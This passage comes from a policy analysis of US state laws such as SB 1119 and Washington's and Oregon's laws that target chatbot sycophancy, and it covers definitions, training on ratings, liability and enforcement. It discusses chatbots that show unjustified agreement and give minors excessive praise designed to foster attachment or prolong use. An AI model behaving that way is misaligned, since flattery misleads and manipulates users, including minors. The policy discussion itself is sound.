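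Another objection is that nobody can define excessive agreement precisely enough for a statute. The industry coalition found even "social needs" unclear, and asked whether a chatbot that conducts mock interviews would meet them. Excessive agreement is harder to define, because a good chatbot agrees with users who are right. Courts do apply standards such as "reasonable" and "disproportionate", but a developer needs to know before release whether its model will pass. Regulators could adopt a test that separates justified from unjustified agreement, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, and update it when developers learn to train models to pass it. SB 1119 takes a small step toward this by requiring operators to describe how they evaluated harms and cite the public benchmarks they consulted.

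Restricting user feedback would also have a drawback, because ratings help developers avoid bad replies, as they did at Chai. A law could let engineers use ratings to find faults but limit their use in rewards and release decisions. This would still remove some useful training data, including from products that rarely give personal advice, so a law that limits unjustified agreement may be less wasteful than one that limits the use of ratings.

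Companies also worry about liability for trivial mistakes. TechNet, a trade group, objected that under SB 243 a glitch that delayed a three-hour notice could lead to a lawsuit. SB 1119 partly addresses this concern by allowing private suits only for actual harm, and for emotional harm only if the distress is serious.

### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, none of the new state limits on flattery had taken effect, so no American regulator could have penalised a company under them. SB 243 and New York's law were in force, but neither limits flattery. The state suits against OpenAI rely mainly on general consumer law. European regulators do not appear to have publicly fined any company under Article 5 over a flattering chatbot.

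The first tests will come under Washington's and Oregon's laws, starting in January 2027. Washington's law is more likely to be tested against a general assistant because it defines a companion more broadly. A plaintiff there will have to persuade a court that a minor received excessive praise, that the praise was designed to foster attachment or prolong use, and that the company's measures against it were unreasonable.
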